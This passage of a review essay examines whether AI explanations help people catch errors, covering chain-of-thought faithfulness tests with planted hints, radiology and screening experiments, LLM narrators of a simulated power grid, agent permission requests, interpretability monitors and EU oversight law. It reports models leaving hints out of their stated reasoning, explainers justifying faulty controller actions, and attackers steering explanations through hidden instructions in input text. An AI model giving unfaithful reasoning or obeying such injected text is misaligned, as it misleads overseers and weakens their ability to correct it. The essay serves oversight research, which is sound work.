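In the study by Vogl and colleagues, pilots with the panel understood the current situation less well on average, but were much better at predicting what would come next, which is the ability an operator needs to see a failure coming. These results only partly support the study's conclusion that the panel raised workload and reduced awareness, and its recommendation to hide the panel by default.

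The evidence on workload is also doubtful. The largest difference was in multitasking efficiency, which Vogl and colleagues had reversed so that higher scores meant a heavier workload. Pilots scored lower with the panel (−0.76 and −0.83) than without it (−0.62 and −0.64), so they apparently multitasked better with it. The pilots' own workload ratings did not differ significantly. These inconsistent results make the study a poor basis for deciding whether to show such panels.

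The study is more convincing on who should decide to automate a task. Pilots understood the situation better when they made that choice themselves, with or without the panel. This agrees with the 1995 experiment, in which people who took part in decisions kept a better understanding of events. However, one of the questions asked which tasks had recently been automated, which is easier to answer for pilots who had chosen to automate them.

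Pilots who made the choice also spent less time looking at the fuel task while it was automated. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as well-founded trust. It could equally be a problem for supervision. The automation was designed to score only about 80% on that task, and a pilot who looks away will notice a mistake later. The experiment did not test whether pilots caught failures. The panel showed how busy the pilot was and when the software would switch tasks, but it did not show that the automation was about to go wrong.

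### Telling operators where the AI is weak

Operators can also learn about a system before they supervise it. In the first of two experiments in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), people steered a simulated ship clear of collisions with an imperfect decision aid. Those who learned from the instructions which features of the situation the aid used followed its advice more and performed better. Knowing this seems to have helped mainly by reducing underreliance. But knowing which features an aid uses also shows an operator what it ignores, which could help them recognise a situation it will handle badly.

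In *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) studied operators who used an AI system's advice while controlling a process that kept changing. The operators and the AI together performed better when the operators had an explanation of where the AI was weak. This is one of the more encouraging results for explanations in supervision, because the process continued to change while the operators decided what to do. However, joint performance does not directly measure how many failures the operators caught, since some of the improvement could have come from following good advice more often.

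A description of a model's weaknesses covers a whole class of situations, and the operator can learn it beforehand. A heatmap or a list of reasons explains a single output and arrives with it, so reading it uses some of the time available to intervene. Engineers can derive a description of weaknesses from records of past failures, without a faithful account of the network's calculations. They might, for example, fit a small decision tree to a model's mistakes and read off the conditions in which it errs most. When researchers tried this with a model that predicts people's incomes, information about the model's performance improved people's decisions.

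Knowing the weak spots also makes monitoring more efficient. Suppose a plant's control program fails in one hour out of 10 during start-ups and one hour out of 500 at other times, and start-ups make up 8% of the plant's running time. In 1,000 hours, the program will fail 8 times during the 80 hours of start-ups and about twice in the remaining 920. An operator who can't stay alert all day could watch closely only during start-ups and be paying attention when about 80% of the failures happen.

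This kind of warning can work even when the system gives no sign of trouble. Before the crash in Tempe, for example, Uber's engineers could have warned operators that the system did not account for people crossing outside crosswalks. An attentive operator who knew this would have had a reason to take over when they saw the woman, whatever the display showed.

The operator still has to recognise the situation in time and remember what it means. A long list of weaknesses would be hard to remember, and a vague entry, such as "may fail in unusual conditions", gives no guidance on when to look. Operators may also become too suspicious in the listed situations and reject correct output, or relax too much in others. Engineers can list only the weaknesses they have found. Retraining a network can remove some of these and create new ones, so engineers need to check the list after every update.

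## Are written explanations from language models any better?

A heatmap can mark a spot on a brain scan, but it can't describe what is wrong there or answer questions about it. A language model, a network trained to produce text, can do both. It might write that a bright crescent under the skull suggests a bleed, and reply when the radiologist asks whether a metal clip could have caused the brightness. This should make a wrong answer easier to catch, provided the written reasons are the ones that led to the answer.

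### How a language model produces its reasons

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. The network uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next word. Software picks a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. If the model gives its answer before its reasons, the reasons are a likely continuation of a text that already contains the answer. They can't have led to that answer, although they may still correctly describe what did.

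Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. The reasoning can then affect the answer, because the network takes it in along with the question. If $x$ is the question, $r$ the written reasoning and $y$ the answer, then

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, r)$$

The last factor depends on both $x$ and $r$, so anything in the question can influence the answer directly, even if the reasoning never mentions it. Suppose a referral letter says that a senior colleague suspects a bleed. The model might answer "bleed" 90% of the time with that remark and 40% without it, while writing about the bright crescent in both cases. A radiologist reading the reasoning could not tell how much the remark mattered.

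A model may need to write out intermediate results to get a long calculation right, but it may not need to for easier questions. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes research on "reasoning theater", which measured models' internal activity and found that some settle on an answer early and then keep producing reasoning that doesn't affect it.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can test a model's stated reasoning by adding a known influence on its answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the answer switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention it.

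In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested whether language models' explanations mention what influenced their answers. They gave models a set of worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and their explanations gave plausible reasons that left out the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's mentioned it 39% of the time.

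More recent results are higher. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 models whose weights are public. Hints influenced 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of them, or 69.7%. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Two newer models had higher rates than older ones from the same developer: DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale compared with DeepSeek-R1 (74.8%), and Qwen3.5-27B (68.3%) compared with QwQ-32B (56.3%).

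Some of the apparent progress since 2025 must come from differences in measurement, because DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in one study and 74.8% in the other. Scores depend on the choice of hints and on the rule for deciding whether a text acknowledges one. *Lie to Me* scored the same reasoning with a language model as the judge and then with a two-stage procedure. The second method raised DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale from 89.9% to 97.6% but lowered OLMo-3.1-32B-Think from 81.0% to 71.9%. A difference of ten points is therefore a poor basis for choosing the model with the most faithful reasoning.

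Operators may also see less of a model's output than these tests examine. Reasoning models usually produce a long private chain of thought and then a shorter answer for the user, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* compared the two. The chain of thought may mention a hint that the answer leaves out, though how often this happens varies greatly between models. A hospital that displays only the final answer could therefore be hiding the more faithful text.

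Even a 90% acknowledgment rate would not mean that 90% of explanations are faithful. A hint is a sentence in the prompt, so it is about the easiest cause to put into words. If glare around a metal clip raised the score for "bleed", the model may have no words for what its layers responded to. The test also does not check the rest of the reasoning, which can be wrong even when the explanation mentions the hint. The rate can also understate faithfulness, because a model whose answers vary between runs will sometimes switch to the hinted option by chance, and then there is no influence to acknowledge.

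### Logic questions and visual puzzles

A written explanation can help someone check a model's answer even if the model did not reach the answer that way, just as a heatmap of a circuit board can help by pointing to the right place. Whether it helps seems to depend on the task. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Ruth Cohen and colleagues that used two tasks, visual puzzles and questions from the American law-school admission test.

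In one experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle three times. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, either written or a heatmap. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation, even though it didn't make them more accurate.

In a second puzzle experiment, with 20 people in each group, people who saw written explanations recovered from 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 37.5% for those who saw the AI's estimate of the probability that it was right. In the first version of their paper, Cohen and colleagues treated this as evidence of a "persuasion paradox". In August 2026 they revised the paper, dropped that phrase and reported that the differences in recovery between the types of support were not significant (p = 0.055), so the result is suggestive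 at best.

The logic questions went the other way. The AI was right on 60% of them, and each group again had 20 people:

| What people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI's answer | 48.5% |
| Answer and probability | 47.0% |
| Answer and explanation by human experts | 55.5% |
| Answer and explanation by a language model | 72.5% |

Only the group with the language model's explanations did better than the AI alone. These people recovered from 47.5% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 35.0% for those who saw probabilities. The accuracy formula used earlier also gives the share of questions they got right when the AI was right:

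$$\frac{72.5 - 0.4 \times 47.5}{0.6} \approx 89\%$$

The same calculation gives 55% for people who saw probabilities. Written explanations therefore seem to have helped people both accept good answers and reject bad ones, which few explanations in earlier experiments did.

SmarterArticles suggests that people can check an argument about a passage by rereading the passage, while they have to translate a description of a visual pattern back into shapes. That would fit the evidence that people check explanations when doing so takes little effort. But in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, written arguments about law-school questions made people less accurate when the AI was wrong, so the benefit isn't reliable even on this task. It would be unwise to draw strong conclusions from either result with 20 people in a group.

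### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

The best evidence for written explanations in a safety-critical job comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Every case had a short description and one or two scans, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, a language model that can also process images, and did not correct any of GPT-4's mistakes.

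| Support | Radiologists | GPT-4 right | Gain over no support | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| Five possible diagnoses, briefly justified | 30 | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | −4.0 to 9.0 |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points | 5.3 to 19.2 |

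Step-by-step reasoning also beat the bare diagnosis by 7.2 points (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). This is a large gain for doctors with an average of 13.6 years in medicine, and much larger than the pooled benefit of explanations over AI-only support.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists to identify and correct the model's errors. To test this, we can look at how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4:

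| GPT-4's output | Bare diagnosis | Five diagnoses (first choice) | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and explanation right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No cases |
| Diagnosis and explanation wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

(The "bare" diagnosis sometimes came with a brief rationale, which could also be wrong.)

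When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasoning followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time, and those who saw only the diagnosis followed it 30.6% of the time. The reasoning apparently did not help radiologists reject wrong diagnoses. They also gave little sign of checking it, since they followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning was wrong than when it was right.

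At least 5 points of the 7.2-point gain came from radiologists following GPT-4 when it was right. Those shown step-by-step reasoning followed at least 90.8% of its correct diagnoses, and it was correct in 80% of cases, so these cases contributed at least 0.80 × 90.8 = 72.6 points to their accuracy. For radiologists who saw only the diagnosis, the contribution was at most 0.75 × 90.1 = 67.6 points. Part of the difference arose because GPT-4 got one more diagnosis out of 20 right when asked to reason step by step.

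Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in two ways and got conflicting results. Step-by-step reasoning still did better than the bare diagnosis in a regression that accounted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct (p = 0.016). But when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% with the bare diagnosis, and the effect was not significant. They point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the support could have made the most difference. The percentages are also consistent with a set of only eight cases, and they are so high that GPT-4 was almost certainly right in all of them. If so, the comparison can't show whether reasoning helps doctors catch errors.

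The experiment is good evidence against the list of five diagnoses. When the first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists shown the list still followed it in most cases, even though alternatives ought to encourage doubt. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities. However, GPT-4 made different mistakes in different formats, and some may have been harder to recognise.

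The radiologists had no time limit. The step-by-step outputs averaged 189 words and the bare diagnoses 63. At 240 words a minute, those take about 47 and 16 seconds to read. After the researchers adjusted for time spent and text length, the gain over no support fell from 12.2 to 4.6 points but was still significant.

### Who follows a wrong explanation

Expertise may matter more for written explanations than for pictures, because a beginner can follow a fluent paragraph without being able to judge it. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared how clinicians and members of the public diagnosed skin diseases from images when given an AI's prediction and various kinds of explanation.

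Zewe (2026) reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the AI made non-experts more accurate, but mainly because they deferred to it. They trusted the language model's explanations whether these were right or wrong, and found vague or generic ones more convincing. That preference is worrying in anyone whose job is to catch mistakes, because vague explanations are hard to contradict.

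The clinicians, who were primary care providers, were better at resisting wrong advice. They are apparently the same clinicians who did best with the prediction alone in HospiMedica's report. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that with written explanations, the physicians' confidence matched their correctness more closely, although their accuracy did not rise significantly. Doctors who can better tell when they might be wrong could ask for a second opinion in the right cases, if there is time.

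### Screening proposals for MIT Solve

A larger experiment isolated what a written explanation adds to a recommendation. MIT Solve runs a competition for projects that address social problems, and people screen the submissions before experts choose among them. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 evaluators made 3,002 screening decisions on 48 submissions. Some worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendations, and some saw the same recommendations with written reasons.

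Evaluators who had AI assistance were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially when it advised rejecting a project. The AI's written reasons increased this agreement further but did not improve the decisions. Evaluators agreed more when the reasons were persuasive and consistent across criteria, so they seem to have taken coherence as a sign that the recommendation was sound.

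The results changed somewhat between versions of the paper. The 2025 abstract reports that evaluators did better with either kind of AI support than without it. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes a 2026 version in which bare recommendations improved decisions and recommendations with reasons did not. In that version, the reasons also led evaluators to reject more projects that an independent expert panel would have advanced. In both versions, adding reasons to a recommendation made evaluators follow it more but did not improve their decisions.

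The setting was not safety-critical, and the evaluators may have had less at stake than a radiologist does. A decision was "correct" only in the sense that the panel agreed with it, whereas whether a scan shows a bleed is a matter of fact. But the extra agreement with rejections has a parallel in medicine. If a project is wrongly rejected or a tool wrongly labels a scan normal, nobody is likely to catch the error later, because the project or patient gets no further attention.

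### A narrator for a power grid

In all these experiments, a person judged one finished case at a time. Some developers now propose adding a language model to a running system to describe in plain words what the automation is doing. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) tested this idea on a simulated controller for the German power grid. The controller estimated demand from incoming readings and adjusted generation. At every step, a language model received the controller's estimate, the latest reading, the forecast and the chosen action, and wrote one sentence to explain the action. The researchers tried GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini.

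First they falsified the demand readings for ten steps by adding 600 megawatts, about one and a half times the controller's usual error. The controller partly discounted the false readings, but by the end its estimate had drifted by 490 megawatts. None of the 30 explanations written during this time suggested that the readings might be wrong. At the last step, GPT-4o described the increase in generation as a "routine response" to rising demand.

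That sentence was a faithful explanation. The controller did raise generation because its readings showed higher demand. But the readings were false, so an operator who trusted the sentence would have misjudged demand on the grid. An accurate account of the automation's reasons isn't enough for an operator when both the account and the automation rely on the same false data.

It isn't clear how serious this failure is. Raval and colleagues tested only one size of error and did not check whether a simple statistical alarm would have detected it. Zero warnings in 30 is compatible with a true warning rate of up to about 10%. The language models saw one step at a time, so they had no history that could reveal a drift, and they were prompted to concentrate on practical implications rather than the mathematics.

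In the second test, the controller had changed generation in the wrong direction, even though its own planner ranked an action in the opposite direction higher. The language models justified these actions in 80–95% of the 20 cases given to each model. Raval and colleagues call these rates upper bounds because the models were asked why the controller had chosen the action, which implied that it was right. A neutral question, such as whether the action fitted the data, might have produced more objections. The controller could change generation by at most 5 megawatts at a time on a grid of about 50,000 megawatts, so none of the "wrong" actions would have done any harm.

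Raval and colleagues also found that an attacker could steer the explanations by hiding instructions in the text that accompanied the readings. They proposed remedies, such as giving the language model a second, independent estimate of demand or asking it directly whether a reading fits the recent trend, but did not test them. The study shows that a fluent explanation can hide a fault, but because no operators took part, it does not show how many would have believed the explanation. An experienced controller with other instruments might have noticed the drift anyway.

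### Approving an agent's actions

Language models increasingly take actions as well as give advice. An AI coding agent, for example, can edit files and run commands, but often has to ask its user for permission first. The request usually includes a written description of the proposed action, and the user has to judge from that description whether the action is safe.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes why overseeing agents is difficult. Users have to judge whether each step is accurate and safe, and foresee what it might lead to, while trying to get their own work done. Agents often work faster than people can follow. Early evidence suggests that people who use coding agents mostly respond with quick, intuitive judgements, as people tend to do when decisions become routine. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) warns that any additional aid that helps developers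 understand the agent also adds to their workload.

The approval rate alone doesn't show whether this oversight works. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 are harmful, a careful user should approve 990. Someone who approves all 1,000 without reading them has an approval rate only one percentage point higher, but stops none of the harm. A useful test would plant harmful requests among ordinary ones and count how many of the harmful ones people refuse, with and without the agent's written reasons.

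How long a user has to intervene after a permission request depends on the action. The user can take as long as they like before approving, and can often restore an edited file afterwards. But a command that deletes a database or sends an email takes effect at once, so the user can only intervene before approving it.

### Turning internal activity into text

A model's stated reasoning is part of its output, so it can leave out whatever training did not encourage the model to include. Another approach uses a separate tool to translate the model's internal activity into words. The tool takes the numbers that a layer has computed and describes what they represent. If a hint in the prompt changed the answer, the tool might detect that the model was responding to the hint even though the written reasoning never mentioned it.

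In a December 2026 update from Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey reports that this kind of translation is proving tractable, whereas fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools on deployed models, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Like any explanation in words, these descriptions can be fluent and wrong, but researchers can test them with planted hints, just as they test stated reasoning. A monitor can also search thousands of descriptions for signs of trouble and alert the operator only when it finds one. The operator can then respond to a warning instead of evaluating a paragraph, but still needs to know how often the warnings are false.

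## What does help a person intervene in time?

Explanations are only one way to help a person catch a network's mistakes. Developers can also use a simpler model, have it refer low-confidence cases to the operator, give the operator better controls, or make the system stop automatically. European law requires that a person be able to oversee a high-risk system, but mostly does not specify how.

### Five abilities and a postponed deadline

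Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to give the people who oversee them five abilities. According to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, these people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do and monitor it for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override or disregard the output in any situation, and halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar.

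The list covers every step of an intervention, from noticing an error to acting on it, but sets no minimum time for a person to complete them. It requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A stop button that nobody could reach within the two to four seconds available in Tempe would arguably not meet that requirement.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's duty on automation bias is hard to enforce. They also argue that the Act focuses on the companies that supply systems and does too little about design and context, which also cause overreliance. For example, a supplier can warn radiologists about automation bias but has no say in how many scans the hospital expects them to read in an hour.

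Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The first high-risk systems were due to comply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the date because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists the deadline as 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas, such as employment and critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Medical devices are in the second group, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, so most tools that read brain scans have until August 2028.

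The amending law, available on EUR-Lex, also leaves gaps in what Article 14 covers. It adds industrial machinery to the products, such as cars and aircraft, to which Article 14 does not apply directly. Rules for each sector are supposed to add matching requirements, for machinery by August 2028. Systems already on the market when the Act's requirements start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private hospital that buys an AI system to read scans in 2027 could therefore use it for years without Article 14 ever applying.

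### Can people do what the rules expect?

Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't perform the oversight the policies call for. Relying on this oversight therefore gives false reassurance about faulty algorithms and lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms cause.

Green would instead put the burden on institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. For an algorithm that reads scans, this evidence might come from planting known errors among ordinary scans and counting how many radiologists catch in a normal shift.

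Much of the evidence on explanations supports Green's doubts. Neither heatmaps that exposed a model's bias nor GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning clearly helped clinicians reject wrong answers. But people do sometimes catch a system's errors on the job. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied call workers who use a computed risk score to help decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect need investigation. A technical glitch made some scores wrong, and the workers were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases.

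The tool's users had no explanation of the score, but they could look up the family's correct history in the data system even when the tool had miscalculated it. This independent information probably explains much of why they followed wrong scores less often. That does not mean they caught every one, and the study was not a randomised experiment. Still, it is evidence from real decisions, and full automation would have acted on the wrong scores.

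*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) makes a related case for human control without relying on accountability or autonomy. Even someone who should normally defer to an AI may have reason to doubt a particular output, such as evidence that the case lies outside what the system was built for. A radiologist has such a reason if they know that the patient had surgery yesterday and the tool was given only the scan.

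This argument fails when the person has no extra information or no time to use it. Gaube and colleagues accept that people sometimes cannot oversee a system, and warn that a badly designed arrangement makes them responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. It seems reasonable to keep a human decision where the person has information the system lacks, and to test whether they use it.

### Models simple enough to read

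Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use inherently interpretable models, which are simple enough to read directly and so need no separate explanation that might be unfaithful. One of Rudin's example models predicts that a defendant will be arrested again within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest.

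Anyone can apply this rule in a few seconds and see what would change its answer. An operator can do the same with the combination alarm described earlier, using its table of four scores to look up what happens without the faulty sensor.

Rudin argues that simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age or blood pressure. For example, the reoffending rule was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use and whose formula is secret. Rudin also argues that many different models usually fit such data about equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple.

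This argument is strong for tables of facts but weaker for images, because the brightness of a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin's group has built image networks that compare parts of a picture with learned examples and add up the similarities. A radiologist could follow the addition, but opaque layers still calculate how similar two patches are. So an interpretable model may not yet fully replace a deep network for someone reading scans.

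Being able to read a model also doesn't guarantee that people will notice its mistakes. In experiments published in 2021, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York flats with help from a model. Some saw only its prediction, while others also saw its formula, which multiplied each feature of the flat by a fixed amount and added the results. People who saw a formula with only two features were better at working out what the model would predict. But seeing the formula did not lead people to follow the model more closely when that would have helped, and it made them worse at correcting its large mistakes.

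One such mistake concerned a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model overpriced because it added the same amount for every bathroom. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula overloaded people with information, so they paid less attention to the unusual flat. The participants were not estate agents, who might have spotted the mistake anyway. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a faithful, readable model solves the problem. Such a model may help mainly before it is used, when experts can examine its rules and remove bad ones.

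### Handing over doubtful cases

A network can also help by indicating which of its answers need a second look. A network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90 of every 100 answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Software can then accept the confident answers and pass the rest to a person.

Suppose a tool reads 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong. The 200 scans with the lowest confidence scores contain 35 of these errors. A radiologist who reads only those 200, and is right 92% of the time, makes 16 errors. The tool's other 800 answers contain the remaining 15, so the total falls from 50 to 31 although the radiologist reads only a fifth of the scans. But nobody checks those 800 answers. If the hospital buys a new scanner and the tool misreads its images with high confidence scores, the number of unchecked errors could rise without any more scans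 reaching the radiologist.

A case that is hard for the network may be even harder for the person, so handing over the network's least confident answers isn't always best. Some methods instead estimate whether the network or the person is more likely to be right on each case. In 2023, Dvijotham and colleagues tested one of these, CoDoC, on past breast-screening images from Britain. It would have cut false positives by 25% without missing more cancers and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. A test on past cases can't show how clinicians would behave once they knew that every case they saw was difficult.

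A randomised Swedish trial with about 106,000 women gives better evidence from routine work. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, most images went to one radiologist, and those with the highest AI risk scores went to two. According to results published in 2025, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women this way, compared with 5.0 under the usual arrangement, and did 44% fewer readings. They also saw marks showing suspicious areas, so the trial can't separate the effect of the marks from the effect of directing attention. The score measured the risk of cancer, not the network's uncertainty.

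A car can also hand control to its driver when it reaches its limits. Gaube and colleagues consider taking over less demanding than detecting a system's individual errors. But the driver still needs to understand the situation, and there is almost no chance to do that two seconds before a collision.

### Telling people how reliable an answer is

A system can show how reliable each answer is and let the person decide, instead of choosing which cases the person sees. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of doing this. In the study, 272 people judged from a table of facts whether someone earned more than $80,000. The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It was right on 32 of the 40 cases (80%).

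One group of participants saw the model's confidence in each answer. Another saw the model's accuracy "for similar individuals", such as 82.5%. To calculate this, Behzad and colleagues fitted a decision tree to the model's mistakes, which sorted people into sets with similar characteristics. The same kind of description of a model's weaknesses helped operators in the experiment by Rieger and colleagues.

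| What people saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and accuracy for similar individuals | 81.5% |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% |

People who saw either kind of case-by-case information scored higher on average than both the model alone and people working without AI, which few studies of explanations find. But the researchers tested only the gains over working without AI for statistical significance, and they recruited the no-AI group separately instead of assigning people to it at random. The more elaborate description of the model's weaknesses did no better than a plain confidence score, and the decision tree behind it was only 66% accurate at predicting the model's mistakes.

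The most useful result comes from the eight cases the model got wrong, which Behzad and colleagues had chosen so that the reliability information gave a fair warning on four and was misleadingly high on the other four. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, people who saw either kind of reliability information followed the wrong answer less often when there was a warning and more often when there was not. People's trust therefore followed the reliability information even when it was misleading. Whether this information prevents harm depends on how many of a system's serious errors come with low confidence. A hospital can measure this on its own scans before it switches on the display.

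### Nine real alarms in 509

A monitor alerts the operator only when it detects a likely error, whereas a confidence score appears on every case. The monitor therefore takes less of the operator's attention, but when errors are rare, it is hard to keep the number of false alarms down.

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, 10 of which are serious errors. A monitor catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the other decisions:

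| | Serious error | No serious error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9 | about 500 | about 509 |
| No alarm | 1 | about 9,490 | about 9,491 |

Only about one alarm in 57 is real. In general, if $e$ is the share of decisions that are errors, $s$ the share of errors that the monitor catches and $f$ the share of sound decisions that it flags, then

$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{e\,s}{e\,s + (1-e)\,f}$$

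Catching all 10 errors instead of 9 would barely raise the share of alarms that are real, because the 500 false alarms would remain. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate $f$ would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%.

In principle, the monitor still saves time. At two minutes each, checking its 509 alarms takes 17 hours, while checking all 10,000 decisions would take 333. But people tend to respond to fewer alarms when most are false. In experiments by Bliss and colleagues in 1995, about 90% of participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. An operator who did this here would investigate about nine of the 509 alarms and would probably miss every real error if they picked those nine at random. People with more at stake presumably respond more often, but each false alarm still takes time from other work and gives them a reason to take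 the next one less seriously.

In 2021, Wong and colleagues evaluated a widely used model from the software company Epic that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat within hours. The evaluation covered 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. At the alert level they studied, the model would have flagged 6,971 stays, or 18%. Only 843 of these, about one in eight, involved sepsis, and the model missed another 1,709 cases. Clinicians had failed to give antibiotics in time in just 183 of the 843 stays. Staff would therefore have had to respond to about 38 flagged patients for each one whose treatment the alert might have sped up.

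In 2022, Adams and colleagues reported better results for another sepsis alert system, TREWS, in five American hospitals. They studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the rate of death in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower, after adjustment for differences between the groups. The study did not randomize confirmation times, so clinicians may have responded faster to patients who were easier to treat. But the result suggests that an alert can help if clinicians trust it enough to respond and still have hours to act.

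Requiring two monitors to agree can reduce false alarms. If a second monitor has the same error rates and its errors are unrelated to the first one's, both will flag 8.1 of the 10 errors and about 25 sound decisions. One alarm in four is then real, but the pair misses about one more error than a single monitor would. The improvement disappears if the monitors make the same mistakes. The language models that explained the simulated power grid relied on the same false readings as its controller, and a second monitor that uses those readings could fail in the same way.

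### Controls made for brief interventions

An alarm is useful only if the operator can respond effectively. With many systems, the operator can only let them continue or shut them down. A shutdown can be expensive and slow to reverse, so operators hesitate to order one.

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, proposes controls that change a system's behaviour for a limited time or a single case, after which it returns to normal. The chapter describes six levels, in order of the mental effort they require:

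| Level | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pauses the system | Halting automatic parking until some children have passed |
| 2 | Takes over, or changes one result | Driving by hand past roadworks |
| 3 | Changes data, thresholds or rules for now | Making a parking car turn further from a tree |
| 4 | Makes a change to see its effect | Raising the level at which a pump triggers a warning |
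| 5 | Makes a change for a future period | Reducing garden watering for several days |
| 6 | Changes several linked processes | Delaying household appliances until there is solar power |

Only pausing the system and taking over seem realistic for an operator who has seconds to act. Changing a threshold requires some idea of what the change will do, so it suits a plant controller who has minutes.

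Herrmann's best example is the emergency brake assistant in lorries. When cars join a motorway close in front of a lorry, the assistant may brake unnecessarily, so some drivers switch it off and then forget to switch it on again. A better control would pause it for a fixed time, turn it back on automatically and tell the driver. Drivers could then respond quickly without the risk of forgetting to turn it back on, though the control wouldn't help them recognise a wrong decision by the assistant. The system could also record each pause, so that engineers know what to fix if drivers keep pausing it at the same junction.

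Herrmann still sees a role for explanations. A driver whose parking car is heading for a tree can intervene more precisely if they know whether a dirty camera missed the tree or the software misread it. But a message such as "rear camera blocked" may be enough, and takes far less time to read than an account of the network's calculations.

The proposal has not been tested yet. Herrmann derived the six levels from a theory of how people plan actions and found no complete interface of this kind to study, only single features such as a heating system's party mode. Even good controls can fail if workers lack support, because, as Herrmann points out, many employees will dare to reject an AI's result only if their organisation backs them. A technician who ignores an order to replace a pump needs to know that the manager won't blame them for every pump that later breaks.

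### Acting without waiting for a person

Sometimes no alarm or control lets a person respond in time. If too many operators would miss the deadline, the system needs an automatic fallback that puts it into a safer state without waiting for a person to act.

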